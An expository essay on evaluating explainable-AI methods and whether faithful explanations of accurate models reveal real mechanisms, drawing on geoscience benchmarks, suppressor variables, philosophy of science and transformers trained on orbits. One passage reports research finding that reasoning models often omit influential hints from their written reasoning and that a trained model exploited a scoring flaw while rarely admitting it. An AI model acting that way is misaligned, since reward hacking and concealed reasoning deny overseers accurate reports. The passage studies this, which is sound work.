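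Researchers still use removal tests to choose between methods. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) compared methods by deleting the highest-scoring regions of radar images and measuring how much the rain forecasts deteriorated. Integrated Gradients did better than the other methods tested. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, object that such a comparison shows only which of the tested methods is best. Even that method may have missed the inputs that mattered most.

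In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar images. Researchers remove the top-ranked pixels, retrain the model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the model has now been trained on images containing the replacement colour, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information.

However, ROAR evaluates a retrained model, which differs from the one that needed explaining. Suppose a hospital deletes test A from every record and retrains the infection model. If tests A and B usually agree, the new model will rely on B and be about as accurate as before. A will look unimportant even if the original model depended on it entirely. ROAR therefore measures the information in the data more than how a particular model used it.

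Pixel-removal tests give unstable rankings of explanation methods. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a method can score well when researchers remove the most relevant pixels first and badly when they remove the least relevant first.

### Randomizing the model's weights

Another group of tests keeps the input the same and damages the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed the best-known version, which scrambles the model's weights and checks whether its saliency maps (attributions drawn as heat maps over an image) change. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so an explanation that stays the same after the scrambling can't describe what the model learned.

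For the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the explanation. For a deep network, researchers have to test whether the explanation depends on the weights. They replace the weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively until the whole network is random, and compare the new saliency map with the original. In another test, they train a model on shuffled labels, so that it has no true pattern to learn, and compare its maps with those of the properly trained model.

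*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that are independent of the model's weights and training data, although both had performed well on other measures. Their maps could therefore look convincing without revealing anything about the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the randomization test because it highlighted the relevant object and produced different maps for a random network. The outcome of the test therefore depends on the task as well as the method. One likely reason is that when an image contains a single object on a plain background, a map from almost any network will highlight that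 object.

Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model's weights, not that it describes their effect correctly.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by inventing the problem themselves. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and gave them the spatial correlations found in real observations. They then defined a made-up regional climate variable as a sum of local effects:

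F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each Cᵢ is a piecewise linear function that equals zero when the temperature at point i is average. With the average map as the reference input, the true contribution of point i is therefore Cᵢ(xᵢ). The team trained a network on 900,000 of the maps, and it explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in F on the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

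They then measured how well each method's map correlated with the true contributions. The correlation averaged about 0.8 for input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients, one variant of LRP (LRP-z) and a method that sets each input to zero in turn. It averaged close to zero for the plain gradient, which is still useful but measures how sensitive the output is to each input, not how much each input contributes. For example, the output may be very sensitive to the temperature at one point, but if that temperature is average today, it contributes nothing.

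Another LRP variant, which follows only positive signals back through the network, gave every region the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when the Atlantic lowered it.

This benchmark is easier than it looks because F is a sum, so its inputs don't interact, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness always rank sets of points the same way. With the average map as the reference, removing a set of points lowers F by their total contribution, while keeping only those points lowers F by the total contribution of the others. The two drops always add up to the same total, so the set with the highest comprehensiveness also has the lowest sufficiency. The infection example was harder because A and B interact.

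*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) describes the team's next benchmark, in which a network had to decide whether circular or square frames covered more area in an image of 65 × 65 pixels. The network was right in just over 99% of 50,000 test images. Relative to a blank image, every pixel of a circular frame counts towards the answer "circles" and every pixel of a square frame counts against it.

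| Method | Approximate correlation with the true answer in the example images |
|---|---|
| LRP-composite (different rules for different layers) | 0.8–0.9 |
| Input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with positive signals only | 0.1–0.2 |

They also subtracted 1 from every pixel, much like converting a temperature from kelvin to Celsius, and adjusted the network's first layer so that its outputs stayed exactly the same. The pixels of the frames were now zero, and input-times-gradient and most LRP variants gave the bodies of the frames no credit, because these methods can't assign credit to an input of zero. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for networks, produced much the same map as before. A geoscientist who changed units could therefore get a different explanation of an unchanged prediction.

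Higgs and colleagues built a benchmark in which the inputs do interact. They used the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection famous for its chaotic behaviour:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

They trained a network to predict the state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They then derived three reference answers from the equations. The first is the system's sensitivity to each variable, which corresponds to the plain gradient. The second weights that sensitivity by the variable's current value, which corresponds to input-times-gradient and LRP. The third accumulates the sensitivity along a path from a reference state, which corresponds to Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

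Methods agreed well with the reference built to match them and poorly with the others. The correlation between score magnitudes was 0.86–0.99 for matched pairs and 0.19–0.33 for mismatched pairs, excluding the LRP variant that follows only positive signals. Methods that disagree may therefore each be accurate about a different quantity.

The explanations could differ most from the references in the regions where the network forecast best. Higgs and colleagues think this is because errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities. The references come from the equations, not the network, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a flawed network would also score badly. The synthetic benchmarks have the same limitation, although Mamalakis and colleagues reduced it by training on far more data than a real study would have.

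### Comparing methods on climate data

Real climate data provide no known correct explanation to check a method against. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, used networks that predict the decade from a map of annual temperatures. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1920 to 2080. For one map from 2068, Deep SHAP and LRP-z gave some areas opposite signs, so a scientist could have drawn different conclusions depending on the method.

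Bommer and colleagues scored each method on five properties: faithfulness, response to randomization, robustness to small changes in the input, concentration on a few features, and agreement with a region chosen in advance. They converted the results into skill scores, on which 0 is no better than a random map and 1 is perfect. For a measure q whose ideal value is zero, the formula is

skill = 1 − q / q(random map).

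Bommer and colleagues found that input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z were the most faithful methods on the simpler of their two networks, with scores of up to about 0.6. Gradient-based sensitivity methods were less faithful but responded better when they randomized the network's weights, a test on which scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. No method was best at everything, and they advise researchers to decide which properties their task requires and then test for those. They chose LRP-z for their own task and suggest adding a sensitivity method to see other aspects of the network's decision.

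These rankings don't transfer reliably. LRP-composite, which clearly ranked first on circles and squares, was less faithful on the climate maps, though its explanations were simpler and more stable. Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient often score low across the three rankings in the 2025 review that criticised ROAR, one of which uses data from the same climate model.

Some of the properties that explanations are scored on may not be desirable. Robustness scores, for example, penalise an explanation that changes sharply after a small change in the input. But Higgs and colleagues note that the climate itself may respond sharply to a small change near a tipping point, and a faithful explanation of a good model should then change sharply too.

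### When a language model explains itself in words

When a language model writes its explanation in sentences, it is less obvious what the explanation should be faithful to. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, imagine a system that recommends changing a drug's dose and justifies this with attributions such as +0.15 for kidney function. They argue that practitioners need to know why the recommendation makes clinical sense, and that generative AI can explain this. Their design principles draw on earlier research and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They did not measure whether such explanations are faithful, and they list this among the questions developers still have to answer.

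If a model writes "I lowered the dose because the patient's kidney function is poor", that is a claim about the model's computation. A researcher can test it by changing the kidney value and seeing whether the recommendation changes. "Guidelines advise a lower dose when kidney function is poor" is a claim about evidence, which a doctor can test by reading the guidelines. Either claim can be true when the other is false. For example, the model might have copied the dose from an earlier note in the file and then cited a real guideline that happens to support it.

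The guideline may matter more to a doctor deciding what to prescribe, but only the claim about the model's computation helps someone judge whether the model will be right about the next patient. An explanation that uses the word "because" should make clear which kind of claim it is, and it needs a test suited to that kind.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what drove its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. They then kept the cases where the hint had switched the model's answer to the hinted option, so any reasoning that didn't mention the hint had left out something that drove the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and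 DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

They also trained a model in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Both named models date from early 2025, and the rates for current models may be quite different. Models can also often answer the questions used in the test without writing out any reasoning. On a task too hard to do that way, more of the reasoning that produces the answer may have to appear in the text. The hint test can't measure how much, because it detects only the influences that researchers plant.

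## Why a faithful explanation of an accurate model may not explain nature

Suppose a biologist has a model that predicts a disease accurately, and an explanation of the model that has passed every test of faithfulness she knows. Oh and Jin argue that the explanation still may not describe how the disease works, even if both it and the model are perfect.

### Two approximations in a row

Let f be the phenomenon, treated as a function from circumstances to outcomes. Let h be a model trained to approximate f, and let g be the explanation that some method E computes from the model, so that g = E(h). Oh and Jin write the relationship as

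f ← h ← g,

where each arrow means "approximates".

Scientists assess the two arrows separately. They test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. But the biologist wants to know whether h produces its predictions the way f produces its outcomes, through the same causes connected in the same way. She can't learn this from either comparison, because neither uses any information about how f produces its outcomes.

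Oh and Jin work through three cases, and in each the model matches the phenomenon more widely than in the last. The easiest to detect is a shortcut that fails on new data. For example, a network that diagnoses an infection from the markers at the edge of an X-ray does badly at other hospitals.

Some shortcuts never break down on any data that scientists can collect. Suppose genes A and B are active together in every tissue sample anyone has found, and only A causes the disease. A model that uses A and a model that uses B make identical predictions on all these samples, so their test scores are identical too. A faithful explanation of the second model names the wrong gene. More samples of the same kind won't expose the error. A cell in which only one of the genes is active would settle the matter, but somebody has to create it, and to do so they must already suspect that the two genes need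 separating. (Oh and Jin's own example is the way patients are positioned for an X-ray.)

In the last case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no shortcut. Imagine a crystal that grows by adding a row of one atom, then a row of two, then a row of three, so that after n rows it has n(n + 1)/2 atoms. One program adds up the rows, and another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both are always right, but a faithful explanation of the second describes a multiplication and a halving, neither of which happens in the crystal. A scientist who happened to have the first program would get a true account of the crystal's growth. With the second, she would have equally good evidence, perfect predictions and a faithful explanation, for a false account. Oh and Jin conclude that even with the first program, her belief would be true by luck, which is not enough for knowledge.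 They apply the same reasoning to detailed accounts of a network's internal circuits, which give more information about the network but not about the world.

One reply is to build known causes into the model's design, so that it can't learn a different structure. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe the phenomenon, but only because the modeller put that structure there. The model can also still carry out each step differently from nature, so the same gap reappears at the next level of detail.

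The argument seems sound, but it is less damaging to AI than it may appear. Any finite set of data fits many possible mechanisms, so scientists who don't use AI also need outside assumptions to infer one. The argument also shows only that reliability and faithfulness don't guarantee that the model shares nature's mechanism. They could still be evidence that it does if, for example, training favours simple functions and nature's mechanisms tend to be simple. Oh and Jin would rightly count those assumptions as outside premises, but such premises are much easier to obtain than detailed knowledge of the disease.

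### An input that carries no information about the answer

The gap can appear even in a model with two inputs and nothing hidden. Suppose one microphone picks up a person's voice, y, together with the hum of a fan, n. A second microphone, next to the fan, picks up only the hum. The voice and the hum are independent of each other. At one moment y is 1 and n is 2, so the inputs are

x₁ = y + n = 3, x₂ = n = 2.

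The model h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ outputs 1, the exact value of the voice at this moment, and it will be correct at every other moment too. With (0, 0) as the reference input, the attributions are +3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. They are faithful because the model adds x₁ and subtracts x₂. A removal test would confirm that x₂ matters to the model's output, because setting x₂ to zero changes that output from 1 to 3.

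Yet x₂ alone carries no information about y. Someone who listened only to the second microphone couldn't tell whether anyone was speaking. If the hum rises to 5, the attributions become +6 and −5, although the voice and the model's output are still 1. Even with the average input as the reference, x₂ gets a non-zero score whenever the hum is louder or quieter than average.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes such a variable as independent of the target but dependent on the target once the other input is known. In the example, knowing only that x₁ = 3 leaves the voice uncertain, but learning that the hum is 2 shows that the voice is 1.

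*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model might use age to correct for the patient's normal level. Age would then get a negative attribution in older patients, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that growing older protects against the disease.

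The noise doesn't have to cancel perfectly for this to happen. In another of their examples, x₁ contains the target plus noise, x₂ contains only noise, and the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear model weights the inputs in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

If c is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is twice as spread out as the noise in x₂, the ratio is −1.6. The input that contains no information about the target therefore gets a larger weight, in absolute value, than the one that does.

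### What Haufe and colleagues ask of explanation methods

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it calls an input important only when that input is statistically associated with the target:

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent.

Many popular methods lack this property. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the output of various methods on a simple two-input problem, and most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and counterfactual explanations among the methods that fail, but note that the result for Shapley values may depend on how the calculation treats absent inputs.

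Switching to an interpretable model doesn't help, since x₁ − x₂ is already one of the simplest models. Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model's weights without knowing how its inputs are related. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, the same weights would combine two separate pieces of evidence instead of cancelling noise.

They think the underlying problem is that researchers invent algorithms before looking for uses for them. They want researchers to begin by asking what users need to know, and to turn this into a formal problem that defines a correct answer. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They would work on extra qualities such as robustness only after that.

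Pattern, a method that relates a linear model's output to each input separately, meets the requirement in these examples. For the microphones, it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. These scores are a better guide to where the voice can be heard but a worse guide to the model, since an engineer who disconnected the second microphone because of its zero score would ruin the predictions. As with the two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared, the right method depends on whether the question is about the model or the data.

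The requirement also has a cost that Haufe and colleagues don't discuss. It considers one input at a time, so it excludes causes that work only in combination. Suppose these four kinds of people are equally common:

| Gene | Protein level | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Low | No |
| Off | High | Yes |
| On | Low | Yes |
| On | High | No |

Someone who knows only the gene, or only the protein level, cannot predict the disease better than chance. A method with the statistical association property must therefore rate both as unimportant. But both are causes if the gene and the protein vary independently and a mismatch between them makes people ill.

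Alternatively, the protein level may normally follow the gene, and the disease may reverse that level. The gene is then a suppressor, like the second microphone. Both stories produce the same table, so they lead to the same model and the same faithful explanation. But a drug that corrected the protein level would cure patients in the first story and leave them ill in the second.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* concludes that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and that the effect probably varies a lot between fields. It recommends simulating realistic data with known answers for each application and testing the explanations on that data.

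### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A scientist usually explains one model, but training could have produced many others that predict about as well. Researchers call the collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L is a model's error on the data and h* is the best model in a class H, the set is

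R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε},

where ε is the extra error that the researcher will tolerate. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that finding the whole set is generally infeasible for neural networks. In practice, researchers train the same network many times with different random choices and keep the versions that come close to the best.

Li, Wang and Barnard (2024), in *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences*, show how much the explanations can differ. They trained a random forest, XGBoost (both built from many decision trees) and a neural network to predict a property of palladium, gold and platinum nanoparticles, using data from simulations of the particles forming at different temperatures. The models explained 74%, 74% and 75% of the variation, and all had an average error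 of 0.03. The rankings of the particles' features were similar for the two tree-based models but notably different for the neural network. When the team applied three explanation methods to the neural network alone, the results matched on some important features but differed in the order of others.

Another of their examples is closer to a decision a chemist might make: predicting which of 1,513 compounds inhibit an enzyme called BACE-1. Four kinds of model had accuracies between 77% and 82%. Li and colleagues used LIME to explain the predictions for two molecules. For one of them, the same chemical fragment counted towards the prediction in some models and against it in others. A chemist using these explanations to decide whether to keep that fragment would reach opposite conclusions depending on the model.

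These explanations may all be faithful, because different models can use the same fragment differently. The disagreement might also disappear if the models were better. The nanoparticle models left a quarter of the variation unexplained, so they could differ considerably. The BACE-1 models differed in the classes they predicted as well as in their explanations, so some of the conflict comes from wrong predictions. But explanations can conflict even when every prediction is correct. In the example of genes A and B, one model can rely on A, another on B and a third on their average, and no available sample will distinguish them.

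Li and colleagues suggest exploring a set of good models and choosing those that best match scientists' expectations and knowledge. That may be sensible for a manufacturer who wants advice about the settings she can control. But it is risky for discovery, because it discards the models most likely to show an expert something unexpected.

Another option is to look for features that matter across the whole set of models. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) reports that using many models instead of one can bring attributions closer to the known correct answer. Agreement between models would rule out accidents of one training run, but it wouldn't rule out a suppressor. In the microphone example, there is only one best linear model, and every model close to it must also subtract the hum.

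### Possible explanations and actual ones

Philosophers have asked what a scientist can still learn from a model under these conditions. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* begins with a much simpler model, which the economist Thomas Schelling built to study segregated neighbourhoods. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated.

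Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of what could produce the phenomenon. Mild individual preferences could segregate a city even without institutional racism. This is not yet a how-actually explanation, which would require evidence that real people move for this reason. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Years later, surveys and other studies provided limited evidence for Schelling's mechanism, which did not require examining how individual coins moved in the model.

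Sullivan argues that neural networks are similar, and that link uncertainty limits what we can learn from them more than opacity does. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | What connects it to the phenomenon | What it can help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies skin cancer from photographs | Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer | Why a doctor should investigate a particular mole |
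| Predicts many diseases from medical records | Partial knowledge, and signs that the network relies on earlier doctors' decisions to order tests | Which correlations deserve further study |
| Predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very little, since the network also uses grooming and the way people pose | Almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Given five photographs of each man, the third network identified the gay man in a pair 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that hormones don't explain grooming or the conventions of dating photographs, and the network's high accuracy did not strengthen its link to the theory.

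Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan still gives these models too large a role in explanation. Jensen compares them with phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without giving the mechanism behind them, like a formula fitted to years of tide records. On this view, the models are already well connected to data but lack the causal mechanism behind the patterns they find. This seems a better description of most trained networks. Unlike Schelling, who had a mechanism and needed data, a biologist with an accurate network still needs the mechanism.

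Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, draw a similar comparison and argue that people mostly build machine-learning models without using the relevant field's theory. If so, we have little reason to expect a model's internal structure to match the theory's.

The philosopher Carlos Zednik treats explanation methods more modestly, as tools for exploration. A biologist can use an attribution to decide what to study next without believing it describes the disease. Oh and Jin accept this, but add that even a how-possibly explanation needs outside support. Without it, researchers can't tell a feature that might matter in nature from one that only helps prediction in the training data.

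Juan Durán defends a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. According to Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Durán and Nico Formanek argue that extensive testing can justify a model's results even if nobody understands how the model works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. If a well-tested model predicts that a patient will fall ill, a biologist may be justified in believing it. But the tests checked who fell ill, so they don't justify a belief about why.

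### Testing an explanation as a scientific claim

The history of scurvy shows how a cure can fail when no one knows why it works. In the 18th century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave them to its sailors. But the cure failed unpredictably for more than a century. Some crews had boiled the juice or kept it in copper, which weakened it, and others had switched to West Indian limes. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, which also made a cheap synthetic version possible.

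Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, use this story to argue that an explanation suggested by AI should meet the same standard as any other scientific explanation. It has to make a prediction that could turn out false, and the prediction should separate it from rival explanations. To make this precise, they borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains some evidence E:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)].

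It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the evidence is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

Suppose the biologist thinks genes A and B are equally likely to be the only cause. More samples with both genes active would fit the two hypotheses equally well, so her probability for A would stay at 0.5 whatever she finds, and the power would be 0. If she instead edits some cells so that only B is active, she expects them to stay healthy with probability 0.9 if A is the cause and 0.1 if B is. Her probability for A will then be 0.9 if the cells stay healthy and 0.1 if they don't, so the power is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Boge and Mosig look for tests with power close to 1, where the rival hypothesis also predicts the opposite result just as strongly.

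They also describe a published case that they think meets their standard. Pharmacologists wanted to know why some compounds act on two proteins instead of one. Christian Feldmann and colleagues trained models to recognise such compounds and used Shapley values to find the atoms that contributed most to the predictions. In several compounds, these atoms formed a complete caffeine structure. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which suggests that the models relied on that structure. Feldmann's team then searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a different group of caffeine-based molecules acted on the same two proteins.

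Boge and Mosig go too far in concluding that a real connection between caffeine and this behaviour is the only reasonable explanation left. The misclassified compounds contain caffeine but, as far as anyone has recorded, act on only one protein, so caffeine can't be sufficient by itself. The 2008 study adds molecules that fit the hypothesis but doesn't show what happens when chemists remove the caffeine. A better test, which Boge and Mosig themselves propose, would be to alter the caffeine structure and see whether the effect disappears, or to compare large, varied groups of compounds with and without that structure.

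Jürgen Bajorath, who co-wrote the original study, has since warned in *From scientific theory to duality of predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) that researchers often fail to distinguish between explaining a model, interpreting the explanation and establishing a cause.

### What has to come from outside the model

Oh and Jin name several sources of outside support, including independent theory, systems whose structure is known, and intervention on the phenomenon itself. They leave open how much support is enough.

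Theory is usually the easiest to consult, but it helps least with really new discoveries. Boge and Mosig describe a network that recognises tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair. Its heat maps highlighted mucus-rich areas, which pathologists already associated with the defect. This match makes the network more credible, but Boge and Mosig point out that almost all of the explanation came from existing knowledge and that the heat maps led to no new prediction about the disease. If the maps had highlighted something unfamiliar, theory could not have confirmed it.

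Scientists can check whether their whole procedure finds the right mechanism by testing it on a system whose structure they already know. They might simulate a disease with causes they have chosen, or train a network on planetary orbits, for which they know the law. If the procedure can't recover a known mechanism, they have little reason to trust it with an unknown one. Success is weaker evidence, because it applies to a new system only if that system resembles the tested one in the ways that matter, and scientists may not know what those ways are.

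Intervening on the phenomenon itself, not just on the model, is the most direct of these tests. Researchers can learn whether a cell uses gene B by switching the gene off in the cell, whereas deleting it from a model's input only shows whether the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for mechanisms found inside networks. It treats such a mechanism as a source of precise hypotheses about the world, which researchers should test with new experiments or data, if possible without using the model.

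Even a successful intervention can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupted the birds' singing at once, but the birds recovered their song after researchers permanently destroyed the region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depended on the region, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region itself contributed.

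## Learning a physical law or only predicting its effects

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network trained to predict has also learned a mechanism, because physicists already know the mechanism. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very well, but they gave no reason for the ellipses and applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and a single force,

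F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same formula also works for a cannonball.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only on positions would learn Newtonian mechanics. The question matters for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Scientists hope that these models learn the principles behind their data and can therefore help with problems they were not trained on.

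### A transformer trained on orbits

The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and varied the masses and orbits at random. They left out the pull between planets because it is very small. For each system, they recorded the coordinates of the sun and planets either every week or every six months to form a sequence of 1,000 observations.

They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next item in each sequence. Language models choose from a fixed vocabulary, so the team cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a word. The network had 109 million weights. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

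### The inductive bias probe

A small set of examples always fits many patterns, and a learning algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to extend the examples in some ways rather than others. A physicist who knows Newton's laws expects two planets in the same state (the same masses, relative positions and relative velocities) to behave alike, however they got there. Vafa and colleagues test a network for the same tendency. They fine-tune it (continue its training) on small datasets whose answers depend only on the state, then look at how it answers new cases. They call this test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't read the network's activations.

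The simplest version uses a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The team gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled sequences and asks it to label others. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they calculate two measures:

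R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer to sequences that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes sequences with different states. Both are necessary, since a network that gave every sequence the same answer would score perfectly on R-IB. The team rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

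A transformer trained on the counter's moves scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, although its top prediction was always a legal move. In Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, the transformer's top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. It was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board, and the transformer seems to have relied on the part it needed.

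The probe misses some useful knowledge, so a network with a low score may still have learned something about the board. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored slightly higher than the trained one on R-IB (0.71) and much higher on D-IB (0.84). Yet when the team fine-tuned both networks to judge which player had more discs, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Across the networks the team compared, though, better scores tended to go with better results on such tasks.

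A solar system's state varies continuously, so counting identical answers doesn't work for orbits. The team instead fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which each answer was a linear function of the state. They compared its answers with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

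This comparison may seem unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network couldn't infer that mass from positions. But the network still did badly when the team used pairs of bodies with comparable masses and gave it two of the correct answers for each trajectory, which partly answers the objection.

### The force laws

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. They began with our solar system and supplied 1% of the true forces, but the predictions for the rest were poor. They then used 9,000 simulated systems for training and 1,000 for testing, and had the network predict only the size of the force. The training data included two correct forces from each test system. Since the masses in a system don't change, the network only had to learn how the force varied with distance.

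The team summarised the network's predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to five random samples of the predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
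| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The team repeated the procedure with an oracle that based each prediction on the two most similar states in its training data. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's predictions, so the regression software wasn't the reason the earlier formulas were wrong.

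They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each galaxy, but they are probably reading too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and test set. If the predictions follow no simple law, a search for a short formula may return a different one each time by chance. The results show that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that it applied five other laws.

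### Why accurate orbits hid the failure

There are at least two ways to calculate a planet's next position. Newton's way needs only the last two positions. If **r**ᵢ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step i, M is the sun's mass and Δt is a short time step, then

**r**ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ᵢ − **r**ᵢ₋₁ − GM Δt² **r**ᵢ / |**r**ᵢ|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Kepler's method fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions and moves the planet along it. Both methods give practically the same answer, so a test of predicted positions can't distinguish them.

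Two features of the experiment made the failure harder to see. Training rewarded the network only for predicting positions, so representing forces was useful only if it improved those predictions. The simulated planets also didn't pull on one another, so every orbit in the data was a perfect ellipse. Predictions that relied on ellipses would have failed in a solar system with two heavy stars, but the simulations didn't include one.

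### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how Vafa's team set up the training. They first point to the 7,000 bins, each a strip of space. A bin starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read each bin's true coordinate from the numbers the network had learned for it. The probe explained only 86% of the variation, and a circle in real space became four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate a force accurately from inaccurate distances. However, the probe used only these learned numbers and could find only a linear relationship. The network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers may have contained better spatial information than the probe found.

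They studied the effect of the bins in smaller networks trained on sine waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33),

where R² is the share of variation the probe explains. According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

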